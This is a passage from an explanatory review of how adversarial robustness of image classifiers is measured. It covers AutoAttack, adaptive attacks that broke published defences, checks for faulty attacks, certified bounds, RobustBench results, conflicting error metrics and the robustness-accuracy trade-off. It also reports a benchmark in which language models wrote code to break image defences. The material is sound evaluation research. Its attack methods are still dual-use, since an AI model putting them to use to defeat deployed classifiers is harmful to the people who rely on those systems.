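The second, APGD-T, uses the same search but aims at particular wrong labels and replaces the loss with the "difference of logits ratio". Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each label before it converts them into probabilities. The ratio is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.5, but it would make the model so confident that the usual loss became almost flat, leaving APGD-CE with no gradient to follow. Aiming at each wrong label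 separately also helps, because lowering confidence in the right label and raising confidence in a particular wrong one can lead the search to different inputs.

FAB-T, the third attack, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's label. It can succeed where the other two get stuck, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* dropped it because it added little for its models.

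The last is the black-box Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that help. Since it uses no gradients, it can expose gradient masking that defeats the other three.

The variety of attacks matters more than the number. Carlini and colleagues warn against running many near-copies of one attack. For example, the Basic Iterative Method is PGD without a random start, so adding it to a test that already includes PGD achieves little.

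### The worst case for each input

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on ten pictures. Attack A fools the model on pictures 1 to 4, an error of 40%, and attack B fools it on pictures 4 to 8, an error of 50%. The adversarial error is at least 80%, because a real attacker can choose the better attack for each picture, and at least one of the two works on each of pictures 1 to 8. Reporting only the stronger attack's 50% would understate the error.

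As a formula, with a(xᵢ) for the picture that attack a produces from xᵢ:

adversarial error ≥ (1/n) · Σᵢ max over attacks a of 1{ f(a(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ }

The maximum has to come inside the sum. Taking the average first and then picking the worst attack gives 50%.

AutoAttack reaches this figure by running its four attacks in order and passing only the pictures the model still classifies correctly to the next attack (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*). In the example, attack B would only need to try pictures 5 to 10, and the total would still be eight errors.

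Carlini and colleagues find that the error under the strongest single attack is often close to the per-input figure in practice. They still recommend the per-input figure, partly because it gives a way to compare two defences when one does better against attack A and the other against attack B.

### What re-testing found

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test, unlike a fixed set of attacks, which is the same for every model. Carlini and colleagues think a defence's results against non-adaptive attacks have very limited value. Researchers have learned this mostly by breaking each other's defences.

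In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven relied on masked gradients rather than real robustness, and adaptive attacks got past all seven. Carlini and colleagues report that the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them, and they urge developers to release their code and trained models.

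Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure. Most of the defended models did no better than undefended ones.

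The team chose the thirteen defences to cover different ideas, so they were not a random sample. But the team reported on every defence it chose. The developers of twelve of the defences replied, and all agreed that the attacks worked.

The developers' mistakes were mostly in method. Nearly all had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused one that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack a poor objective, so even a perfect search would have ended on an image that the model still classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They also found that several defences, when combined with adversarial training, gave less robustness than adversarial training alone.

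Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to make this detective work more routine. They identified six ways in which gradient-based attacks fail, each with a warning sign that software can check:

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A component has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Use a smooth approximation (BPDA) |
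| The gradient is random or very noisy | The cost varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the picture | Average over many points or runs (EOT) |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier point fooled the model but the final one does not | Return the best point, not the last |
| The search stops too soon | The cost is still improving by 1% or more over the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
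| The attack ignores part of the defence | The picture fools a simplified copy but not the full model | Attack the whole defence |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the cost function |

The third fault was in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. An attack could find an adversarial example, move away from it and report failure.

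Pintor's team tried the checks on defences that earlier researchers had broken, using 100 test pictures for each. The table below gives the adversarial error under the kind of test the developers used, under AutoAttack's automatic search with each of its two cost functions, and under an attack with the faults fixed.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, usual cost | APGD, logit ratio | Repaired attack |
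|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 5% | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| k-winners-take-all | 33% | 65% | 72% | 91% |
| Random input transformations | 68% | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Ensemble diversity | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 23% | 97% | 32% | 99% |

Training a network with defensive distillation saturates its last layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The computer then can't calculate a usable gradient, so the original attack failed on 95 out of 100 pictures. Using the raw scores instead raised the error from 5% to 99%, which showed that the network had almost no robustness.

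The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to spoil the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient at any one point means little. Pintor's team averaged the gradient over 2,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, took more steps and made the attack return the best point it found. The error rate rose from 33% to 91%, but two of the warning signs were still present, so the true error may be higher.

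The ensemble defence was originally tested with only 10 steps of PGD. Running 100 steps raised its error from 52% to 100%.

Neither of AutoAttack's loss functions was consistently better. The logit-ratio loss completely broke distillation, where the usual loss found only one error, but the usual loss found three times as many errors on the last defence in the table. On k-winners-take-all, both found far fewer errors than the attack that dealt with the noisy gradient directly.

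As a control, the team ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, neither of which masks its gradients. The errors were 100% and 52% respectively, and neither run showed warning signs. A lack of warning signs doesn't prove that the measured error is correct, because the checks, like software tests, only rule out the faults that the tester looked for.

### Checking the attack for faults

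Other checks need only the error counts. Some comparisons between these counts must give a particular result whatever the model is, so any other result means that the attack is at fault.

Raising the perturbation budget should not lower the measured error. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so any change that fools the model at the smaller budget also works at the larger one. If the error falls anyway, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist, perhaps because the step size no longer suits the budget.

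An iterated attack such as PGD must do at least as well as a single-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method. If it finds fewer errors, the likely causes are a mistake in the code or a bad step size. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for one image. The loss should move fairly steadily in the attacker's favour, and if it jumps around, smaller steps may help.

At very large budgets, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. An L∞ budget of 0.5, for example, lets the attacker turn every picture solid grey. With no limit on the size of the change, the error should reach 100%, since the attacker can swap the picture for one of a different class. An adversarial example therefore always exists, and an attack that fails to find one has got stuck. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so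 any claim that the median distance to the nearest adversarial example is larger than this must be wrong.

White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If gradient-free attacks find errors that PGD misses, the gradient is probably masked. RobustBench flags a result as possibly flawed when the Square Attack finds more errors than the gradient-based attacks. Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking with random noise, by trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred pictures. If any of these changes succeeds where the real attack failed, the real attack needs improvement.

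If a model's error is lower on adversarial examples than on clean pictures, that is also a sign of a fault, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. The attack may be altering pictures the model already gets wrong and accidentally causing it to get some of them right.

In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio described a subtler cause, which they called label leaking. They trained networks on fast gradient sign examples made from ImageNet photographs, and some networks then classified the altered photographs more accurately than the originals. The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step changes the picture so predictably that a network can learn to infer the label from the change. Using the model's own prediction in place of the correct label avoids this.

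If an attack fails and none of these checks explains why, the tester can disable parts of the defence and try again. A randomised defence should become easy to break once the tester holds the random choices constant, and so should a model with all its protective components removed. If either still resists, the attack isn't working. Researchers who invent a new attack should first try it on a model they know to be weak, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

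Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a guarantee. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not pass them all.

### The error at every budget

A tester can run several of these checks at once by plotting the adversarial error against the budget, as Biggio and Roli recommend. The curve starts at the clean error, where the budget is zero. It should never fall and should eventually reach 100%. If it dips or levels off early, the attack is failing at those budgets.

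An attack that looks for the smallest damaging change, such as those of Carlini and Wagner, can produce the curve with only one attack per picture. The tester sorts the results and reads off the error at any budget. Suppose a test set has five pictures. The model already gets one wrong, and the smallest changes that fool it on the others are 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness steps. The error is then 20% at a budget of zero, 40% at 4/255, 60% at 8/255 and 100% at 12/255.

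PGD works within a fixed budget, so the simple approach is to run it again for every point on the curve. It is faster to run a binary search on each image for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, the next run uses 4/255, and if that fails, the one after uses 6/255. Four runs are enough to find the smallest successful budget among sixteen candidates, provided the attack never fails at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one.

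Plotting error against perturbation budget also avoids relying on a single budget that happens to favor one model. Two models can have the same error at 8/255 even if one fails on most of its vulnerable images at 2/255 and the other doesn't fail on its vulnerable images until 7/255.

### Certified bounds

Even a strong attack gives only a lower bound on a model's adversarial error. An upper bound requires proofs that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. Suppose that for 45 of 100 test pictures, the model's answer is correct and has such a proof. Its adversarial error on that test set is then at most 55%. If an attack breaks 30 of the other pictures, the error is at least 30%, and the remaining 25 pictures are undecided.

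For a linear model, a short calculation can prove that an input is safe from every permitted change. In the previous section's example, an L∞ budget of 0.25 could shift the score of a 784-pixel digit by at most 1.96, so a digit whose score is on the correct side of the boundary by 2.5 is safe.

Deep networks are harder to certify. One method starts with the range of values allowed for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, the range of each value inside the network. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the picture is safe. But the ranges widen at every layer because the calculation allows for combinations of values that no real picture could produce, so the method fails to certify many safe pictures.

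Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the picture can alter the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the method typically can't certify a result against every change too small for people to see, and that it takes a lot of computing.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible. But in 2019, the best defences without proofs appeared to withstand far larger changes than anyone could certify. They also point out that a proof covers only the pictures the tester checked, not new ones.

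### RobustBench in 2026 and the dispute over its budgets

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model it lists. It also restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, because certain designs repeatedly defeat standard attacks without making the model robust.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results as of July 2026. The lowest adversarial error among 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 was 24.72%. *VanillaBench* ranks models by AutoAttack results alone, so its top model differs from the one that topped the leaderboard's own list in April. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, the lowest error was 55.22% at the same budget. On ImageNet, it was 37.88% at half that budget. The newest model on any of the lists dated from 2024.

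These errors are still lower bounds. Pintor's team ran AutoAttack's two gradient searches on six well-regarded defences, five of them from RobustBench, and then removed the limit on perturbation size for ten pictures per model. The attack still failed on at least two pictures for every model, and on all ten for one model. The team did not produce a stronger attack on these models, so the published errors may be nearly right. But a search that fails with no limit on perturbation size may well be missing errors at 8/255.

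Lorenz and colleagues object to the budget rather than the attack. They argue that 8/255 is unrealistically large because a simple detector can spot the altered pictures. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break a picture down into coarse and fine patterns, then looks for the traces that attacks leave. They multiplied each attack's success rate, defined as a share of all pictures, by the detector's false negative rate, the share of altered pictures that it missed.

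On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an ordinary network on every picture, but one version of the detector caught every altered picture, so the combined success rate was 0%. Two attacks that look for the smallest possible change did far better, and the detector did little better than chance against them. DeepFool had a combined success rate of 53%, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner had 43%.

This is good evidence that AutoAttack's pictures are easy to recognise, but weaker evidence that a detector would protect a real system. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that attackers who try can evade ten other detectors. Part of the result probably also arises because AutoAttack can use the full 8/255 even when a much smaller change would do, which a real attacker worried about detection would avoid. The network in the experiment also had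 no adversarial training, so tiny changes were enough to fool it. On a robust network, the smallest changes that fool it would be larger and perhaps easier to detect.

A different complaint is that one budget and one distance cannot describe everything an attacker might do. MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including colour changes and elastic distortions, each at 20 strengths. It ranks the models separately by average and worst-case performance.

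### Automating adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and few researchers put in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested defences for every ten that proposed them. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate the work, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples. They gathered 51 working implementations of published image defences, along with 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. For each defence, a language model received the code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it could change each picture, and had to write a program that altered them. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures was less than half its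 accuracy on unaltered ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences, broke 11 of the 51. It worked through the same stages as a human attacker, and most of its failures came early. It got 31 defences running in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, made a fast gradient sign attack work on 13 and extended it to a successful PGD attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the model never found the right fix. Ordinary software problems also caused many failures. For example, no language model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 tidy course versions.

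Detecting a masked gradient may be easier to automate than writing an attack that gets around it. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 11 of 12 setups known to have masking, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. The attack-writing scores in *AutoAdvExBench* come from models of early 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

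## Counting the errors and reading them beside clean error

Once the attack has finished, the tester has to turn the results into a number. Researchers calculate this number in several ways, and they often give different measures the same name.

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 inputs. The model classified 800 of them correctly before the attack and still classifies 480 of those correctly after it, so the attack caused 320 new errors. The other 200 inputs were wrong before and stayed wrong, but 60 of them changed from one wrong label to another. In a separate targeted attack, the tester picks a wrong label for each input in advance, and the model gives that label for 100 inputs.

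| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All errors after the attack | 520 / 1,000 | 52% |
| New errors, among inputs the model first got right | 320 / 800 | 40% |
| Changed answers, whether right or wrong | 380 / 1,000 | 38% |
| Drop from clean accuracy to robust accuracy | 80% − 48% | 32 points |
| Hits on the chosen label | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |

### One name for several counts

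The 52% is the adversarial error as defined at the start. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), on systems that recognise a radio transmitter by quirks in its signal, uses this count but calls it the attack's "success rate". On that definition, an attack that does nothing has a success rate equal to the model's clean error.

The 40% is the attack success rate in its more usual sense. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound with other inputs, uses this version so that the model's ordinary mistakes can't inflate the attack's score. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar target recognition, also uses it but calls it the "fooling rate", and treats it as the same quantity as the "attack success rate" and the "error rate" in the 2014 study by Goodfellow and colleagues. But that study counted errors over the whole test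 set, so its figures are adversarial errors. *SAIPAS* also averages the rates for each class, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. If an attack fools the model on all 10 inputs of one class and none of the 90 in another, the average is 50%, although the attack worked on only 10% of the inputs.

The 38% includes every changed answer. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines the attack success rate this way. If a model calls a dog a wolf before the attack and a fox afterwards, the attack counts as a success, even though both answers are wrong. A change from a wrong answer to the right one also counts. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) makes a related distinction between how stable a model's answers are and how often they are right on altered inputs. With only two labels, changing a wrong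 answer always makes it right. Making a model's answers more stable can therefore lower its accuracy on altered inputs if it is wrong more than half the time.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out that changed answers and wrong answers are nearly the same when the model is accurate and the alterations are small. That is reasonable for a good digit classifier, but much less so for robust ImageNet models, which often misclassify a quarter of the unaltered photographs.

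The 32 points are the errors that the attack adds. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, call this drop in accuracy the "adversarial error". They wanted to know how it grows with the perturbation budget, and the drop suits that purpose because it starts from zero for every model. They found that for small budgets it grows roughly in proportion to the budget, for models ranging from a linear digit classifier to large photograph classifiers. But their "adversarial error" would be 32% for the model above, while the usual definition gives 52%.

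The 10% applies only to targeted attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides targeted hits by all the inputs, but untargeted successes by only the inputs that the model first got right. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) excludes misclassified pictures in both cases. Targeted rates can be very low even for fragile models. In the tests by Su's group, the targeted fast gradient sign method hit its chosen label less than 3% of the time at every setting, whereas a version with ten smaller steps did very well on all 18 models. An attack that misses its target may also push the model into some other wrong answer, so a low targeted rate is weak evidence of a low adversarial error.

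Even "robust accuracy" can change its meaning within a single study. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide by the whole test set in their main results, but when they test transfer between models, they divide by the inputs that the target model classified correctly before the attack. A DenseNet (a type of image network) trained by their method scores 94.65% on the transfer test, above its reported clean accuracy of 82.49%. Robust accuracy above clean accuracy would normally mean the attack was faulty, but here it comes from the change of denominator. As a share of all inputs, the transfer score is about 78%.

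### Converting between the figures

A reader can often convert one figure into another. Let n be the number of test inputs, a the number that the model gets right before the attack, and r the number that it gets right both before and after. The attack has then turned a − r right answers into errors, so:

attack success rate = (a − r) / a = 1 − r/a = 1 − (r/n) / (a/n)

Here a/n is the clean accuracy. If r/n is the robust accuracy, then:

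attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

For the model above, this gives 1 − 0.48/0.80 = 40%.

The conversion works only if every input that counts as right after the attack was also right before it. The simplest way to ensure this is to attack only the inputs that the model gets right and count the rest as errors. If the tester attacks the rest anyway, some may become right by accident. If this happens to 10 of the 200, the measured robust accuracy rises to 49% and the formula gives 38.75%, although the attack still fooled the model on 40% of the inputs it first got right. Both accuracies must also come from the same test inputs.

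AutoAttack meets the condition because it attacks only pictures that the model still gets right, so the formula works for RobustBench results. For the top model in April 2026, the formula gives 1 − 73.71/93.68, or about 21%, while the adversarial error is about 26%.

The share of changed answers can't be calculated from the two accuracies, because they don't measure how many wrong answers turned into other wrong answers. In the example, the share could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. Djilani and colleagues note that their success rate equals one minus the robust accuracy when a model's clean accuracy is 100%.

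### Old errors and new ones

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the adversarial error into two parts:

adversarial error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within the budget of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. A perfect attack would cause new errors on exactly these inputs. In the example, 52% = 20% + 32%. If the attack finds every vulnerable input, the boundary error equals the drop in accuracy that Cubuk's group measured.

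The split matters because the two kinds of error need different remedies. A model needs to get better at the task itself if it makes most of its errors on unaltered inputs too, but it needs a decision boundary further from the inputs if most of its errors appear only after alteration. Zhang's group based a training method called TRADES on this split. It penalises wrong answers on unaltered pictures and, separately, differences between the model's answers to a picture and its altered version. A weight sets the balance between the two penalties.

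### Three models and three winners

The choice of figure can decide which model looks best. Suppose a tester attacks three models on the same 1,000 inputs, and the model from the opening example is model B:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 950 | 800 | 600 |
| Right after the attack | 475 | 480 | 450 |
| Clean error | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| New errors | 47.5% | 32% | 15% |
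| Adversarial error | 52.5% | 52% | 55% |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% | 25% |

Model A has the lowest clean error, and B has the lowest adversarial error by a small margin. C has by far the lowest attack success rate, even though it has the highest clean and adversarial error. The attack success rate is low largely because C classifies fewer clean examples correctly, so the attack has fewer correct answers to change.

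The same thing happens with real models. Wei and colleagues trained ten versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, each with a different form of adversarial training. The version trained with JITTER ranked ninth in both clean and robust accuracy, but fourth by attack success rate. On CIFAR-100, the JITTER version had a clean accuracy of 32.45% and a robust accuracy of 24.39%. The version trained with DIFGSM did better on both, with 41.57% and 28.79%. But its attack success rate was 30.74%, compared with 24.84% for JITTER, so it looked less robust by that measure.

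The main argument for the attack success rate is that it separates robustness from general ability. Djilani and colleagues chose a success rate because robust accuracy depends as much on how good a model was before the attack as on how well it withstands the attack. This is a fair point, especially when a study is about the attack. They report that the success rate of LGV, a transfer-based attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when they used it against a model with a defence from 2020. If they had reported only the adversarial error, the defended model's ordinary mistakes would have far outnumbered the attack's successes and obscured them.

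When researchers compare several attacks on one model, attack success rate and adversarial error rank the attacks in the same order, because the model's clean accuracy is the same each time. The two measures can disagree only when the models differ, and then the success rate can mislead badly. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every picture has an attack success rate of 0%, because nothing can change its answer.

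The success rate is also calculated on a different set of inputs for each model. Model A's 950 right answers probably include many hard inputs that C got wrong before any attack, so C is attacked only on 600 inputs that are probably easier. Su and colleagues repeated their comparison on the 327 pictures that all 18 of their models classified correctly, and the results were consistent with their main ones. A shared set makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out every picture that any model misclassified before the attack.

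The definition of "success" can also make a success rate misleading. In some of their tests, Su and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the wrong label's raw score beat every other label's by a margin of 40. The success rate on one small network, MobileNet-0.50-160, was close to zero, even though tiny changes were enough to fool it and it was among the most vulnerable of the 18 networks. Networks produce raw scores on different scales, so a fixed margin is much harder to reach on some than on others.

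Adversarial error is the better figure for choosing between models because it measures how often each would be wrong under attack, but it should always be reported alongside clean error.

### When only some inputs come from an attacker

By adversarial error alone, B beats A, 52% to 52.5%. Without an attack, however, B makes four times as many mistakes. Most systems receive a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, so what matters to the user is the total error. If a share p of the inputs is under attack:

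total error = (1 − p) × clean error + p × adversarial error

| Share of inputs under attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 9.75% | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| 50% | 28.75% | 36% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 52.5% | 52% | 55% |

The break-even point between A and B depends on the gaps between them. B's clean error is 15 points higher and its adversarial error is 0.5 points lower, so:

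p = 15 / (15 + 0.5) ≈ 97%

B is the better choice only if attackers send more than about 97% of the inputs. C is never the best choice.

A robust model can also be more accurate overall when only a very small share of inputs is attacked. Compared with the ordinary model on the same list, the top RobustBench model loses 1.1 points on ordinary inputs and gains 73.71 under attack, so it is more accurate overall once about 1.5% of inputs are attacked. But Bunzel puts the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, which is higher than the listed ordinary model's. Compared with a model that good, and assuming that model fails on every attacked picture, the robust model is more accurate overall only once about 7% of inputs are attacked.

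The formula treats p as a fixed number, but attackers choose their targets, so p can differ between models. If model A's weakness became known and attackers sent half its inputs, its total error would be 28.75%. If attackers sent only a tenth of the more robust model B's inputs, its total error would be 23.2%, and B would be the better choice after all.

The formula also assumes that every mistake is equally bad and that attackers alter a typical mix of inputs. Neither assumption holds for a spam filter. Only spammers have a reason to attack it, and losing a real email is worse than letting an advertisement through, so testers count false positives and false negatives separately.

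Bunzel argues against combining clean and robust accuracy into a single score, because any weighting hides information. The formula is useful to someone who can estimate p for a particular system, but a researcher publishing results for general use can't know p and should report both errors so that readers can apply their own estimates.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Robust models usually have a higher clean error than ordinary ones. Bunzel measured the gap for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026, and criticised researchers for rarely publishing it. A paper might report that a robust model has a clean accuracy of 84%, but without an ordinary model for comparison, a reader can't tell whether robustness cost 2 points or 10. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points:

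| Test | Compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | Compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The first column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the second also reflects differences in design. It is still rough, because for about half the models Bunzel had no published figure for an ordinary version and used a similar design instead. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4 to 14 points. The ordinary figures also come from many papers and training recipes. Even so, only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

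An earlier result appeared to show a trade-off even among ordinary models. Su and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet, with a clean accuracy of 56.9%, to NASNet, with 82.7%. Their strongest attacks succeeded almost every time, so success rates couldn't separate the models, and they compared the size of the changes instead. They picked out six models that offered the best combinations of accuracy and robustness and fitted a curve to them:

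average L∞ change = 0.029 × ln(clean error) + 0.062

On this curve, halving a model's clean error reduces the change needed to fool it by about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. The change needed is about 0.038 for AlexNet and about 0.011 for NASNet.

Six hand-picked models are weak evidence for a general law, and low accuracy didn't guarantee robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 had a clean accuracy of only 59.1% and was still one of the easiest to fool. Su's group found that a network's family affected its robustness more than its size did.

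Cubuk and colleagues found almost the opposite. Among tens of thousands of network designs for CIFAR-10, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy under attack. Part of the disagreement may come from what each group counted. Accuracy under attack partly reflects clean accuracy, since a model that gets a picture wrong without an attack will normally get it wrong under attack too. Su's group left out the pictures that a model got wrong without an attack.

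### Proofs for and against a trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a trade-off is unavoidable for some kinds of data. They imagined inputs from two classes, each with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time. Each weak feature is mostly noise and leans very slightly towards the right class.

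When 10,000 weak features each lean 0.03 toward the correct label, averaging them cancels out most of the noise, and a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make all the weak features lean 0.03 the other way, and the same classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

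No classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and very high robust accuracy here. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier must give both the same label. Inputs whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of the total. A classifier with a clean error of 1% can get at most a fifth of them wrong when they are unaltered, so it gets at least four fifths right. It must then get at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look like them wrong. Inputs whose strong feature is right make up the other 95%, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right under attack, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of up to 76%.

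In an even simpler example, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into segments, each as long as the attacker's budget, and the right label alternates from one segment to the next. The perfect classifier has a clean error of 0% and an adversarial error of 100%, because the attacker can always push a point into the next segment. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both. This example is less convincing because the push also changes the right label, so the perfect classifier's "errors" are correct answers for the points' new positions.

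Neither example shows that photographs behave this way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are far enough apart relative to the attack budget, a classifier exists that labels every input correctly, with or without an attack. This classifier essentially gives each input the label of the nearest class.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any training set size, there are problems for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but that much data is not enough to learn one that is both robust and accurate. On this view, the trade-off seen in practice may come partly from a shortage of data.

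In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study problems with two classes and classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. They prove that making such a classifier robust to a budget ε moves its boundary away from the ideal one by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth enough. The shift therefore shrinks to zero as ε does. This limits the distance between the two boundaries, but the number of extra errors depends on how many inputs lie between them.

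### What recent training experiments found

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the clean error when they had few training examples, especially on MNIST, probably because the altered pictures served as extra data. With the full training sets, the benefit disappeared and the clean error rose as the attacks used in training became stronger.

Some of the lost clean accuracy also seems to come from poor training methods. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training pictures that a model classified correctly but that lay so close to its decision boundary that a tenth of the usual budget was enough to fool it. Shrinking the alterations to these pictures during training hardly affected the model's robustness but could improve its clean accuracy. Shrinking them for the other pictures greatly reduced robustness. Their new training method uses smaller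 alterations near the boundary, and they report a better balance between robustness and clean accuracy than four standard robust training methods and 14 recent ones. The result shows that the usual robust training methods lose more clean accuracy than necessary, but it doesn't show that a model can become robust without losing any.

Simply mixing more unaltered pictures into training has less predictable effects. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) doubled the weight of these pictures for two CIFAR-10 networks. In the larger network, clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. In the smaller one, clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77% and robust accuracy rose from 43.45% to 44.85%.

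Clean and robust accuracy can improve together. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench on 1,000 photographs. One from 2020 had a clean accuracy of 70.5% and a robust accuracy of 40.0%, while one from 2024 had 79.1% and 53.1%. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as hard to handle, and mentions additional unlabelled data as one way to ease it.

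Most plausibly, a given network trained on a given set of pictures usually loses some clean accuracy when it becomes robust, but better network designs, training methods and data reduce the loss. Nobody has shown how much of the loss would remain with the best possible training.

### How much luck is in the figure

Many of these differences are only a point or two, which can be luck. A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different error. If the measured error is q on n inputs, the usual 95% margin is:

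± 1.96 × √( q(1 − q) / n )

An error of 50% on 1,000 inputs has a margin of about 3 points either way. On 10,000 inputs, the margin is about 1 point. An attack success rate has a slightly wider margin than the size of the full test set would give, because the rate is computed only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. For model C, with a rate of 25% on 600 inputs, the margin is about 3.5 points.

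A half-point difference between A and B therefore means very little. In the 1,000-photograph test above, four of the robust models had robust accuracies between 49.5% and 50.1%. The best and worst of them differed by six photographs, too few to justify ranking them.

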